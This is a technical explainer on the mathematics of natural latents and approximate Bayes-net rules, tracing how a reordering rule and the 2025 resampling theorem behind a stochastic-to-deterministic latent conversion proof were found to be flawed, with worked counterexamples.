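where X<i stands for the variables before Xi and Xpa(i) for the parents of Xi, the nodes with arrows into it. Each term is the information that the earlier variables give about Xi beyond what its parents give.

The Frankenstein rule combines several diagrams over the same variables. If one ordering of the variables is consistent with all of the diagrams, we can build a new diagram by taking each variable's incoming arrows from any of them. The new diagram's error is at most the sum of the original diagrams' errors. A tighter bound counts only the error terms for the arrows used.

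For example, let X1, X2 and X3 be three copies of one fair bit. Each of three diagrams leaves a different variable unconnected and joins the other two with an arrow. Each diagram has an error of 1 bit, because the unconnected variable shares one bit with the rest. Taking each variable from the diagram that leaves it unconnected gives a diagram with no arrows, whose error measures how far the variables are from being independent. The simple bound on this error is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits. In the finer bound, X1 adds nothing because no variable comes before it, and X2 and X3 add one bit each, for a total of 2 bits, which is the true error.

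A reader pointed out that the finer bound, as first published, was missing an expectation in the term for each variable. Without one, the KL divergence from P[Xi|X<i] to P[Xi|Xpa(i)] depends on the values of the earlier variables, so it is a random quantity rather than a number that one can add up. The reader also noted that requiring the bound to hold for every value would make it needlessly strict. If X2 is a copy of a bit X1 that equals 1 once in a thousand times, the divergence for a diagram with no arrow between them is about 10 bits when X1 = 1, but only 0.011 bits on average. One of the authors accepted the correction, and *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* now includes the expectations, with the rule itself unchanged.

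Factorization transfer involves a second distribution Q. If Q factors exactly according to a diagram, then P's error on that diagram is at most D(P‖Q). To see why, write P_G for the product of P's own conditional distributions P[Xi|Xpa(i)]. Then

D(P‖Q) − D(P‖P_G) = Σ E[ D( P[Xi|Xpa(i)] ‖ Q[Xi|Xpa(i)] ) ] ≥ 0.

Among all distributions that factor according to the diagram, P_G is the closest to P. Suppose someone models the rolls of a slightly biased die as independent and fair, and the model is within ε of the true distribution. The rolls are then within ε of being independent, and their distance from independence doesn't include any error from the bias.

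Stitching joins two diagrams that share only some of their variables, such as a model of a control system and a model of its environment, which share the sensors and actuators. Call the shared variables Y and the others X and Z. The rule needs a third diagram, X←Y→Z, which means that X and Z are independent given Y. It also needs an ordering of the variables that is consistent with both original diagrams, and no shared variable may have a parent in X in one diagram and a parent in Z in the other. The stitched diagram's error is then at most the sum of the three diagrams' errors. Without the third diagram's error, this bound can fail. Suppose X and Z are the same fair bit and Y is an unrelated one. Two diagrams with no arrows describe (X,Y) and (Z,Y) perfectly, but stitching them gives a diagram in which X and Z are independent. The stitched diagram has an error of one bit, which is also the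 error of X←Y→Z.

The bookkeeping rules cover steps that start from a single diagram, such as adding an arrow or merging two nodes. The 2023 post left most of them unproved.

### The proof of the fundamental theorem, step by step

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* ends with a worked example, which became the proof of the fundamental theorem. It starts from the theorem's three conditions: Λ mediates, Λ' is a redund, and the two latents are independent given X. For two observables the steps are:

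| Step | Resulting arrows | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stitch the mediation diagram to a redundancy diagram | Λ→X1, Λ→X2, X2→Λ' | Sum of the three errors |
| 2. Add an arrow from Λ to Λ' | Λ→X1, Λ→X2, X2→Λ', Λ→Λ' | No increase |
| 3. Reorder Λ, X2 and Λ' | Λ'→Λ, Λ'→X2, Λ→X2, Λ→X1 | No change |
| 4. Repeat with X1 and X2 swapped, and apply the Frankenstein rule | Λ'→Λ, Λ→X1, Λ→X2 | Sum of the two diagrams' errors |
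| 5. Merge X1 and X2, and reverse Λ'→Λ | Λ→Λ', Λ→X | No increase |

The last diagram means that Λ mediates between Λ' and X, which is the theorem's conclusion. Step 1 introduces an error of ε1+ε2+ε3 and step 4 doubles it, which gives the published bound of 2(ε1+ε2+ε3). With n observables there are n diagrams to combine, so the factor is n.

This diagrammatic proof uses nearly the same argument as Ebtekar's. Adding the arrow in step 2 lowers the error by I(Λ';Λ|X2), the term his proof drops because it cannot be negative. Merging X1 and X2 in step 5 lowers the error by I(X1;X2|Λ). The published bound leaves out this second reduction, which is why the proof without diagrams gave a slightly tighter bound.

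### How reordering can fail

The 2023 rule allowed any reordering of a complete subgraph as long as the new arrows didn't form a loop. Let A be a fair bit, B a copy of A, and C a copy of B. The diagram A→B→C holds exactly. B and C have an arrow between them, so they form a complete subgraph. The rule therefore allowed us to reverse that arrow and leave the arrow from A to B unchanged, which gives A→B←C.

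In the new diagram, A and C have no parents and no arrow between them, so the diagram implies that they are independent and that each of the four combinations of values has probability 1/4. But A and C are always equal, so only two combinations are possible, each with probability 1/2. The error is log₂( (1/2)/(1/4) ) = 1 bit, up from zero. If each bit is replaced with a string of k bits, the error becomes k bits, so no fixed error allowance would make the rule correct.

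The factorisations show what went wrong. Given A, the chain rule allows either order for B and C:

P[B|A] P[C|A,B] = P[C|A] P[B|A,C].

In the original diagram, C depends on A only through B, so P[C|A,B] equals P[C|B]. After the swap, C comes before B and should have A as a parent, but the rule didn't add that arrow, so the diagram has P[C] in place of P[C|A]. Adding the arrow from A to C would make the swap valid, but every pair of variables would then be connected by an arrow. Such a diagram holds for any distribution, so it gives no information about this one.

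### How a reader found the mistake

The mistake came to light in the comments on *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, during a discussion of the worked example's third condition, that Λ and Λ' are independent given X. A reader could not see where the example used this condition. One of the authors answered that stitching requires it, because without it there could be three-way interactions, such as one variable being the XOR of two others.

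The reader thought the Frankenstein rule might serve the same purpose without the condition, and for a while suspected that the rule was invalid. The rule requires all the diagrams to cover the same variables, which the post had left implicit. The reader found that this requirement could be met by adding a new variable to a diagram with an arrow to it from every node already there. This is always allowed because it assumes nothing about how the new variable behaves. With this extra rule, the reader wrote a proof of the theorem that did not use the third condition and would have made resampling unnecessary, and asked whether something in the proof was invalid.

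The invalid step was a reordering. For two observables, it amounts to adding Λ to the redundancy diagram X1→X2→Λ' as a child of all three variables. X2, Λ' and Λ then form a complete subgraph, in which the reader reversed the arrow from Λ' to Λ. The reversal changes the diagram's error from I(Λ';X1|X2), which is the redundancy error, to I(Λ';X1|X2,Λ), which can be much larger. In the exclusive-or example, where Λ contains a coin flip C and Λ' is the exclusive or of C and a private bit of X1, the error rises from 0 to 1 bit. This one published rule was therefore enough to "prove" a false version of the fundamental theorem.

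An author replied with a bigger counterexample of the same kind. The observables are strings of bits that share their first bit and are otherwise independent. Λ contains the shared bit plus random bits of its own, and Λ' contains the shared bit plus XORs of Λ's random bits with the observables' unshared bits. All the starting diagrams hold, but the conclusion fails. The author also identified the reordering as the invalid step.

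The reader objected that the rule, as written, permitted the step. It would also permit reversing the first arrow of A→B←C to get A←B←C, which the reader called "strictly different". For example, if A and C are independent coin flips and B is their exclusive or, A→B←C holds exactly. A←B←C requires A and C to be independent given B, but anyone who knows B can work out C from A, so the error is one bit. The author conceded that the rule was missing some constraints and called this "a mistake on my part".

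The post now marks the rule as wrong and thanks "Oli", evidently this reader, for helping to find the error. The correction was made by 20 May 2024, so the rule stood uncorrected for about six months at most. A conclusion that looked too strong exposed the error. The original proof had not exposed it because it never used the rule in a way that failed.

### The repaired condition

According to the correction, reordering a complete subgraph is still valid if no arrows enter it from outside. Let S be the subgraph's variables. The factors for its nodes then multiply to P[S], and by the chain rule this is true in any order. The nodes outside S keep their parents, so reordering changes neither the factorised distribution nor the error. For example, we can reverse the first arrow in A→B→C to get A←B→C, because no arrow enters the pair A and B from outside.

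The correction adds that this "suffices for the end-to-end example", and the steps in the table confirm it. Just before step 3, the complete subgraph consists of Λ, X2 and Λ'. The only other node is X1, and the only arrow between it and the subgraph runs outwards from Λ. With n observables, the subgraph contains the two latents and all but one of the observables, and the only arrow between the subgraph and the remaining observable again runs outwards from Λ. Step 5 reverses the arrow between Λ' and Λ, and no other node points into that pair either. The original proof therefore still holds after the correction, with the same bound.

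During the discussion, the reader commented that the problem seemed to invalidate "both our proofs", but later withdrew the comment. The worry came from a criterion in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, a 1990 paper by Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl. Two diagrams allow the same distributions exactly when they connect the same pairs of nodes and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pair of nodes that have arrows into the same child but no arrow between them. If one forgets that the parents must be unconnected, almost any reordering seems to break the criterion. The original proof satisfies the full criterion because its reorderings neither create nor destroy a v-structure. The reader's proof fails because it removes the v-structure formed by X1, Λ' and their common child Λ.

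The post's repaired condition is stricter than necessary. If every node in the subgraph has the same set W of parents outside it, the nodes' factors multiply to P[S|W] in any order, so the nodes can still be reordered freely. The correction says that its author had not worked out the most general version.

### One rule for all bookkeeping

In October 2024 Wentworth removed the need for a list of special cases. In a comment on *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, he stated and proved a single rule that covers every valid bookkeeping step. Let G1 and G2 be diagrams over the same variables. If every distribution that factors exactly over G1 also factors exactly over G2, then for any distribution P, the error on G2 is at most the error on G1:

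D(P‖P_G2) ≤ D(P‖P_G1).

As before, P_G is the product of P's conditional distributions of each variable given its parents in G. The proof takes three steps.

1. Let Q = P_G1. The error of P on G1 is D(P‖Q) by definition.
2. Q factors over G1, so by assumption it also factors over G2.
3. Since Q factors over G2, factorization transfer gives D(P‖P_G2) ≤ D(P‖Q).

If a step from one diagram to another is valid for exact distributions, it is also valid for approximate ones, with no increase in error. Only the exact case needs checking, and standard methods exist for reading a diagram's independences off its arrows. If the two diagrams allow the same distributions, the rule applies in both directions and the errors are equal, as in a reordering with no incoming arrows. The rule does not cover the swap from A→B→C to A→B←C, because three copies of a fair bit factor over the first diagram but not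 the second.

Adding an arrow to a diagram is safe because it gives a variable one more possible influence, so every distribution that satisfied the old diagram still satisfies the new one. One commenter doubted this because the two diagrams do not allow the same distributions, but the rule needs the implication in only that direction. A distribution that satisfies the new diagram may not satisfy the old one, so no rule allows us to delete arrows at will.

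The October rule starts from one diagram at a time, so it doesn't replace the Frankenstein rule, which draws on several. Wentworth and Lorell omit the old reordering rule from the appendix on graphical rules in their September 2025 paper, where they state and prove only the Frankenstein rule, factorization transfer and the new bookkeeping rule.

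## How did the 2025 proof turn stochastic latents into deterministic ones?

The 2025 proof took a stochastic natural latent, redrew it from one observable, and then merged its values until that observable determined the result. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that the errors grew by a factor of at most nine. The redrawing step relied on a separate theorem that later proved false, and the merging step also has a gap.

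### Why Wentworth and Lorell wanted the theorem

The deterministic form of the core theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is nearly a function of Bob's. The stochastic form guarantees only what *Minimal motivation of natural latents* calls a stochastic function, meaning that someone who knows Bob's latent can draw a value for Alice's with roughly the right probabilities but can't tell which value Alice's latent actually has.

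But stochastic latents looked more general, since something like the exact bias of a die qualifies only as a stochastic latent, so Wentworth and Lorell used them in their March 2025 draft. They later explained that they already knew deterministic latents gave a cleaner story, but cared more about "maintaining enough generality for our results to bind to reality". The conversion theorem would remove this conflict. If every good stochastic latent comes with a deterministic one that is nearly as good, then assuming determinism increases the errors by only a constant factor.

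They also had a practical reason. The three stochastic conditions have the same form, because each of X1, X2 and Λ must mediate between the other two. A researcher can therefore take measured variables three at a time, treat one as the latent, and test the conditions by calculating three mutual informations. The theorem would imply that for every triple that passes this test, there is a quantity that X1 and X2 each nearly determine.

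### Building a latent from the observables

In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell had shown how to calculate a natural latent without knowing in advance what it is. For each observable Xi, their method draws a fresh value X'i from the distribution of Xi given all the other observables. The latent is the collection of fresh values, X'. For example, if the observables are three batches of 500 rolls of one biased die, the method generates X'1 by drawing a bias from the posterior given the other 1,000 rolls, then simulating 500 new rolls with that bias. The new batch reflects the bias, which all the batches share, but none of the random variation specific to the original first batch.

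The 2025 proof shows that the errors of X' are within a constant factor of the best possible latent's. If some latent has mediation error ε_med and strong redundancy error ε_red, the redundancy error of X' is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red, and its mediation error is no larger than its redundancy error. In the test with 24 noisy measurements of θ, X' had a redundancy error of 2.131 bits, slightly below the 2.139 bits of θ, and a mediation error of 0.001 bits. The bound also implies that no latent in this test can have 9ε_med + 7ε_red below 2.131 bits.

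The proof needed at least three observables, and Wentworth and Lorell had not found a version for two. X' also contains much new noise, such as the outcomes of all the simulated rolls, so it is far from deterministic. They moved to deterministic latents a month later and accepted the loss of this construction, as *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* acknowledges.

The June post also mentioned Pareto-optimal latents. A latent is Pareto-optimal if no other latent lowers one of the three errors without raising another. Wentworth and Lorell considered such latents too hard to calculate and settled for X'. They returned to the idea in 2025 because proving that a latent exists does not require calculating it.

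### The $500 bounty

On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the conversion theorem for two observables. The proof had to show that if a stochastic natural latent exists with errors of at most ε, then a deterministic one exists with errors of roughly ε. They would accept a factor of two or three and judge larger factors case by case. The bound had to shrink to zero along with ε and hold for large ε as well as small. They might also pay part of the money for a convincing counterexample.

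Two noisy bits are enough to show the difficulty. Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that agree 90 percent of the time. When they agree, let Λ equal their common value with probability 0.95 and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, let Λ be a fair coin flip. The stochastic errors of Λ are 0.079 bits for mediation and 0.095 bits for each redundancy condition. Its deterministic errors are much larger, and the simplest alternatives are no better:

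| Candidate | I(X1;X2\|·) | H(·\|X1) | H(·\|X2) | Largest error ÷ 0.095 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Λ itself | 0.079 | 0.453 | 0.453 | 4.8 |
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 4.9 |
| X1 AND X2 | 0.007 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 2.5 |

X1 AND X2 is 1 when both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A reader proposed an example very close to this one as a possible counterexample, because several obvious latents had more than five times the stochastic error. The reader then found that using X1 AND X2 as the latent reduced the ratio to about 2.5. A deterministic latent can have a much smaller error than the obvious candidates, which makes the conjecture hard to refute by example.

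Most attempts at a proof tried to round the latent, for example by rounding the bias of a die, and needed to show that some degree of rounding keeps both errors near ε. One reader tested the idea on two flips of a coin whose bias is either k or 1−k. Keeping the bias gives the smaller maximum error when k is below about 0.08, but replacing it with a constant does better just above that value. A general method would have to switch between the two at the right point, and the reader could not find one that did.

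One participant in the discussion also mistakenly advised against latents that are functions of the observables, because P[X|Λ] then contains zeros that could make the KL divergences very large. The participant later withdrew this advice. The zeros are harmless because they occur only for combinations that the true distribution never produces. The August proof uses such a latent, which is a function of one observable.

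Nobody claimed the bounty. Wentworth and Lorell worked on the problem for most of four months. On 22 August 2025 they announced their own proof, with a factor of nine, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty.

### Resampling the latent

The proof starts with a latent Λ whose three stochastic errors are at most ε. Replace it with Λ', a fresh draw from P[Λ|X1]. Unlike Alice's earlier resampling from P[Λ|X], this draw uses only X1, so X2 can give no further information about Λ' once X1 is known. One redundancy condition now holds exactly:

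I(Λ';X2|X1) = 0.

The other two errors may have grown. To bound them, the proof cites the theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, a companion post. According to that theorem, if I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1) are both at most ε, then

I(Λ';X1|X2) ≤ 9ε.

This takes care of the remaining redundancy condition. For mediation, the proof uses the same theorem again with the variables in different roles. The joint distribution after resampling is

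P[X1] P[Λ|X1] P[X2|X1].

We would get the same distribution by leaving Λ alone and replacing X2 with a fresh draw from P[X2|X1]. X2 is then the latent, and X1 and Λ are the observables. The redundancy errors of X2 are I(X2;Λ|X1), which is one of the original redundancy errors, and I(X2;X1|Λ), which is the original mediation error, so both are at most ε. The resampling theorem therefore gives I(X1;X2|Λ') ≤ 9ε as well.

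So Λ' has errors of 0, 9ε and 9ε. The zero follows from the construction, but both nines depend entirely on the resampling theorem.

### Minimising the errors

Next, the proof replaces Λ' with a Pareto-optimal latent Γ whose three errors are each no larger than those of Λ'. Since I(Λ';X2|X1) is zero, I(Γ;X2|X1) is also zero.

To find out what Γ must look like, Wentworth and Lorell turned the three errors into one objective by giving them weights a, b and c:

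a I(Γ;X2|X1) + b I(Γ;X1|X2) + c I(X1;X2|Γ).

Minimising a weighted sum of the errors is a standard technique, and it is easy to justify for stochastic latents. Given any two latents, we can flip an independent coin to choose between them and include the result in the new latent. The new latent's errors are averages of the old ones, so the achievable combinations of errors form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal latent therefore minimises this sum for some choice of non-negative weights.

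The unknowns are the probabilities P[γ|x1,x2]. For each pair (x1,x2) they must add up to 1, and none may be negative. With a multiplier ν for each sum and a multiplier μ for each probability, the Lagrangian is

L = a I(Γ;X2|X1) + b I(Γ;X1|X2) + c I(X1;X2|Γ) − Σ ν(x1,x2) (Σ P[γ|x1,x2] − 1) − Σ μ(γ,x1,x2) P[γ|x1,x2].

At a minimum, the derivative with respect to each P[γ|x1,x2] is zero. If that probability is positive, its multiplier μ must be zero. Dividing by P[x1,x2] and absorbing that factor into ν gives the first-order condition

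a log( P[γ|x1,x2] / P[γ|x1] ) + b log( P[γ|x1,x2] / P[γ|x2] ) + c log( P[x1,x2|γ] / (P[x1|γ] P[x2|γ]) ) = ν(x1,x2).

The right side doesn't depend on γ, so for a given pair of observations, the weighted sum of logarithms on the left must be the same for every value of the latent that is possible with that pair.

### Comparing overlapping values

Because Γ satisfies one redundancy condition exactly, P[γ|x1,x2] equals P[γ|x1], and the term with weight a vanishes. For the same reason, P[x1,x2|γ] equals P[x1|γ] P[x2|x1]. After applying Bayes' rule and moving everything that does not involve γ to the right, we have

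b log P[x1|γ] − (b+c) log P[x2|γ] = k(x1,x2).

Now take two values of the latent, γ and γ', that are both possible for the same x1. In other words, their distributions over X1 have overlapping support. The proof assumes that every combination of values of X1 and X2 has positive probability, so both γ and γ' are possible for this x1 together with any x2. Subtracting the condition for γ' from the condition for γ gives

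b log( P[x1|γ] / P[x1|γ'] ) = (b+c) log( P[x2|γ] / P[x2|γ'] ).

The left side does not depend on x2, so if b+c is positive, the ratio P[x2|γ]/P[x2|γ'] must be the same for all x2. Both distributions sum to 1, so this ratio must be 1, and the two latent values γ and γ' give the same distribution over X2. The right side is then zero, so if b is positive, γ and γ' also assign the same probability to every x1 that both allow.

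Wentworth and Lorell called this "a big and very welcome surprise". It means the optimal latent behaves like the block label in the exact case, even though the observables have no exact blocks.

### Merging the values

If γ and γ' overlap, we can merge them into a single value. Mediation does not suffer, because

I(X1;X2|Γ) = H(X2|Γ) − H(X2|X1),

and the merged value gives the same distribution over X2 as γ and γ' did. The redundancy errors can't increase either, since the merged latent is a function of Γ and so contains no more information than Γ about anything.

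Once all overlapping values have been combined in this way, each value of X1 is compatible with only one value of the latent. Call the result g. Since X1 determines g, H(g|X1) = 0. The other deterministic condition follows from the identity that links the two kinds of redundancy error:

H(g|X2) = I(g;X1|X2) + H(g|X1,X2) ≤ 9ε + 0.

The mediation error is also at most 9ε, so g is a deterministic natural latent with errors of 0, 9ε and 9ε. The later steps never increase the errors, so the final result has the same factor as the resampling theorem.

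| Step | Uses the resampling theorem? |
|---|---|
| Draw Λ' from P[Λ\|X1], making one redundancy error zero | No |
| Bound the other redundancy error by 9ε | Yes |
| Bound the mediation error by 9ε | Yes, with X2 and Λ in swapped roles |
| Take a Pareto-optimal Γ and apply the first-order condition | No |
| Show that overlapping values give the same distribution over X2 | No |
| Merge them into a function of X1 | No, but the final errors inherit the factor of nine |

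One reader gave the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent if the two signals are nearly independent given the temperature and each alone is about as informative about it as both together. Following the proof, one would draw a new temperature given the state of the mirror, improve that latent until it is Pareto-optimal, and merge its overlapping values. The only possible non-trivial result is a split between temperatures at which the mirror fogs and those at which it doesn't. For this split to work, goose pimples must appear at nearly the same temperatures as fog.

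The middle step of the proof states that a suitable Pareto-optimal latent exists but gives no procedure for calculating it. One author suggested in a reply starting from the resampled latent and improving it until no further improvement was possible.

### The positivity assumption

Wentworth and Lorell assume that P[X,Λ] > 0, so every combination of values of the observables and the original latent has nonzero probability. The resampling theorem makes the same assumption to keep its errors finite. The proof uses it again when comparing overlapping values, to ensure that each x1 can occur with every x2.

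Exact blocks need empty cells, so the assumption excludes the shared-bit example and every other exact natural latent over dependent observables. It also excludes any non-constant starting latent that the observables determine, since such a latent never takes certain values for certain observations. The proof can still end with a deterministic latent, because the assumption applies only to the latent it starts with.

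Wentworth and Lorell expected to be able to drop the assumption that every probability is positive with some extra work, and little is needed when all the variables have finitely many values. One can add a little noise to make every probability positive, apply the theorem, and let the noise shrink to zero. There are only finitely many ways to group the values of X1, so at least one grouping must keep recurring as the noise shrinks. The errors vary continuously with the probabilities, so that grouping satisfies the same bound in the limit. The assumption was therefore a convenience, not one of the proof's real problems.

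### A gap in the Pareto half

Nobody appears to have published a separate assessment of the Pareto half. Harwood and Gillen worked through the proof for about 20 hours before they found a fatal flaw in the resampling theorem. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, the August 2026 post that announced a machine-checked proof by another route, likewise attributes the failure to a single invalid intermediate step.

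Below the August 2025 post, a reader asked whether the authors had discovered the merging property by looking at numerically optimised latents. They had instead found it in the algebra, by setting one redundancy error to zero and seeing the first-order condition simplify. Their optimised latents often lacked the property, and one author explained that it "doesn't always hold for pareto optimal latents; the resampling step is load bearing".

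But a zero redundancy error is not enough either, as the two noisy bits show. X1 and X2 again agree 90 percent of the time. This time, let Λ be a copy of X1 that is wrong 10 percent of the time, with errors independent of X2. Every combination of values has positive probability, and the errors are

I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0, I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0.211, I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0.211.

Resampling Λ from X1 changes nothing, because Λ already depends on the observables only through X1. Λ is also Pareto-optimal, because by Mrs. Gerber's Lemma, a standard inequality for noisy bits, any latent that keeps the first error at zero can lower one of the other two only by raising the other. The proof therefore implies that the two values of Λ, which overlap, give the same distribution over X2, but X2 is 1 with probability 0.18 when Λ = 0 and 0.82 when Λ = 1. No function of X1 matches the errors of Λ. Merging the two values of Λ produces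 a constant, which raises the mediation error from 0.211 to 0.531 bits, and the only other function of X1 is a copy of it, which has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits.

The mistake is in the weights. A Pareto-optimal latent minimises a weighted sum of the errors, but some of the weights may be zero. Here a must be positive and both b and c must be zero, so all the weight is on an error that has already vanished. The equation that compares overlapping values then becomes 0 = 0 and does not restrict Λ. If b or c were positive, a small departure from exact redundancy would raise I(Λ;X2|X1) only to second order but could lower the rest of the objective to first order. However large a is, a small enough departure would then lower the weighted sum, so the minimum would be at a latent with a non-zero redundancy error.

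Even with a correct resampling theorem, the proof would therefore still have needed a way to turn a latent like the noisy copy into a deterministic one with a bounded increase in error. The increase is modest in this example, since the copy of X1 has a largest error of 0.469 bits, about 2.2 times that of Λ, so the example does not contradict the conversion theorem.

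## Where did the 2025 proof fail, and how was the flaw found?

The 2025 proof of the resampling theorem failed at a step that replaces KL divergence with a simpler measure of distance. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood reported the mistake in mid-October 2025. On 31 October, Lorell (2025) wrote in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that he and Wentworth had published the theorem around two months earlier and learned of the error about two weeks earlier. Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample, which showed that the theorem itself was false. Stronger counterexamples soon showed that replacing the theorem's constant of nine with a larger one would not make the theorem true.

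### The resampling theorem

The theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* concerns a latent Λ that is an approximate redund over X1 and X2:

I(Λ;X1|X2) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ε.

The new latent Λ' is a fresh draw from P[Λ|X2]. (The conversion proof draws from X1 instead, which only swaps the names of the observables.) This makes I(Λ';X1|X2) zero, and the theorem bounds the other redundancy error:

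I(Λ';X2|X1) ≤ 9ε.

Like the conversion proof, the theorem assumes that all probabilities are positive, but it does not assume that Λ mediates between the observables.

The claim sounds plausible because if Λ contains only information that X1 and X2 share, then X2 alone should predict Λ about as well as both observables together. A draw from P[Λ|X2] should then nearly reproduce the original joint distribution, and therefore the original errors. Wentworth and Lorell called the claim intuitive but "surprisingly tricky to prove".

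### The three steps of the proof

The first step scales all the errors down. Flip a biased coin that has nothing to do with the other variables. With probability p, let Γ equal Λ; otherwise, let Γ be a constant that Λ never equals. Anyone who sees Γ can tell which case occurred, and the constant gives no information about the observables. Therefore

I(Γ;X1|X2) = p I(Λ;X1|X2),

and the other redundancy error shrinks by the same factor. So does the error after resampling, because a fresh draw of Γ is a fresh draw of Λ with probability p and the constant otherwise. The ratios between the errors stay the same. Any counterexample to the theorem would therefore yield others with errors as small as one likes, so it is enough to prove the theorem for very small errors.

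This step is correct, but it worried an early reader, who commented on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that it "feels like magic" and that everything else made sense. One author explained that they had been looking for transformations that would move a latent from one achievable combination of errors to another, and that scaling was practically the first one they tried. They already had the rest of the argument for small errors, because they liked to try a problem in the second-order regime before attempting a general proof.

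The second step replaces KL divergence with the squared Hellinger distance,

H²(P,Q) = Σ (√P[x] − √Q[x])².

This is the ordinary squared distance between two points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. Unlike KL divergence, the Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. To connect the two measures, write δ for √P − √Q and expand the logarithm in the KL divergence:

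D(P‖Q) = 2Σ√P δ + Σδ² + (2/3)Σδ³/√P + …

P and Q both sum to 1, which makes the first term equal to Σδ². The expansion becomes

D(P‖Q) = 2Σδ² + (2/3)Σδ³/√P + …

Wentworth and Lorell kept only the first term, so that D(P‖Q) ≈ 2H²(P,Q) in nats. They justified the approximation with the standard inequality D(P‖Q) ≥ H²(P,Q), which forces √P and √Q to be close together when the KL divergence is small. They took this to mean that the later terms would not matter.

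The third step is geometry. For each pair of observations, it goes from one distribution over the latent's values to another in three moves:

| From | To | Why the squared distance is small |
|---|---|---|
| P[Λ\|X2] | P[Λ\|X1,X2] | I(Λ;X1\|X2) ≤ ε |
| P[Λ\|X1,X2] | P[Λ\|X1] | I(Λ;X2\|X1) ≤ ε |
| P[Λ\|X1] | P[Λ'\|X1] | Jensen's inequality, applied to the first row |

The last row comes from averaging both distributions in the first row over X2 with X1 held fixed. P[Λ|X1,X2] becomes P[Λ|X1], and P[Λ|X2] becomes P[Λ'|X1]. The squared Hellinger distance is a convex function of the two distributions, so by Jensen's inequality the distance between the averages is at most the average distance.

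Under the approximation, each move has a root-mean-square length of at most √(ε/2). By the triangle inequality, the whole route is at most three times as long. Squaring this and doubling it to get back to KL divergence gives

2 × (3√(ε/2))² = 9ε.

There are three moves, so the factor is three squared, or nine. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to bound the distance from P[Λ|X2] to P[Λ|X1] directly, which would leave two moves and reduce the factor to four.

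### Why the approximation is invalid

The second-order approximation requires the ratio of P to Q to be close to 1 for each outcome. The scaling step does not achieve this, because it multiplies the probability of every original value of the latent by p under both distributions. This shrinks the differences between P and Q but leaves their ratios unchanged.

Two outcomes are enough to see the effect. Let P(0) = 0.9z and Q(0) = 0.1z, with the remaining probability on outcome 1. Reducing z corresponds to scaling the latent down. For small z, the KL divergence is

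0.9z ln 9 + (1 − 0.9z) ln( (1 − 0.9z)/(1 − 0.1z) ) ≈ 1.98z − 0.80z = 1.18z nats,

while the approximation gives

2(√0.9 − √0.1)² z = 0.80z nats.

Both go to zero with z, but the true value remains about 47 percent above the approximation however small z becomes. The discrepancy depends on the ratio of P(0) to Q(0), and it has no upper limit:

| P(0)/Q(0) | KL divergence ÷ approximation, for very small z |
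|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.73 |
| 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 9 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 2.23 |
| 10,000 | 4.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.42 |

For large ratios, it grows roughly as half the ratio's natural logarithm. When P(0) is smaller than Q(0), the approximation is too large instead, but never by more than a factor of two.

Gillen traced the problem to the third-order term of the expansion. In the two-outcome example, δ and √P(0) both shrink in proportion to √z, so (2/3)δ³/√P shrinks in proportion to z, as does the second-order term. At every scale, the third-order term is 0.18z, the second-order term is 0.80z, and the later terms add another 0.20z. The third-order and later terms therefore never become negligible compared with the second-order term, which Wentworth and Lorell kept.

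Much of the argument holds without the approximation. KL divergence is never less than the squared Hellinger distance, so small redundancy errors guarantee small Hellinger distances. The geometry then shows that, for every resampled redund, the average squared Hellinger distance between P[Λ'|X1,X2] and P[Λ'|X1] is at most 9ε. The proof fails at the end, when it converts this bound back to KL divergence, because KL divergence can exceed the squared Hellinger distance by any factor.

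### A counterexample in three cells

A flawed proof can still have a true conclusion, but here the conclusion is false as well. The counterexample that Gillen and Harwood reported has

I(Λ';X2|X1) / max( I(Λ;X1|X2), I(Λ;X2|X1) ) > 10,

where the theorem allowed at most 9. They found it by computer, but a simpler example of the same kind can be worked out by hand. The observables nearly always agree, and a rare disagreement has probability δ (here just a small number, no longer a difference of square roots):

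| X1 | X2 | Probability | Λ | Λ', drawn from P[Λ\|X2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | Fair coin flip | Almost a fair coin flip |
| 1 | 0 | δ | 0 | Almost a fair coin flip |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 − δ | 0 | 0 |

Λ depends only on X1, so I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0. The other original error, I(Λ;X1|X2), comes from the middle row. Someone who sees X2 = 0 expects a coin flip, and in the rare case that X1 = 1 this expectation is wrong by one bit. The average error is about δ bits.

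Resampling from X2 puts a coin flip in the middle row as well. Λ' can now equal 1 when X1 = 1, which Λ never did. For someone who knows only that X1 = 1, this event has a probability of about δ, so it carries about log₂(1/δ) bits of surprise. For someone who also knows that X2 = 0, it carries only one bit. Averaging over all the cases gives

I(Λ';X2|X1) ≈ δ ( ½ log₂(1/δ) − 0.28 ) bits.

Dividing by δ gives the factor by which the error grew:

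| δ | Error after resampling ÷ largest original error |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 4.7 |
| One in a million | 9.7 |
| One in a billion | 14.7 |
| One in a trillion | 19.7 |

The factor exceeds nine when δ falls below about 2.6 in a million, and it grows without limit as δ approaches zero. The table contains zero probabilities, which the theorem excludes, but replacing them with small enough positive probabilities changes the errors by an arbitrarily small amount.

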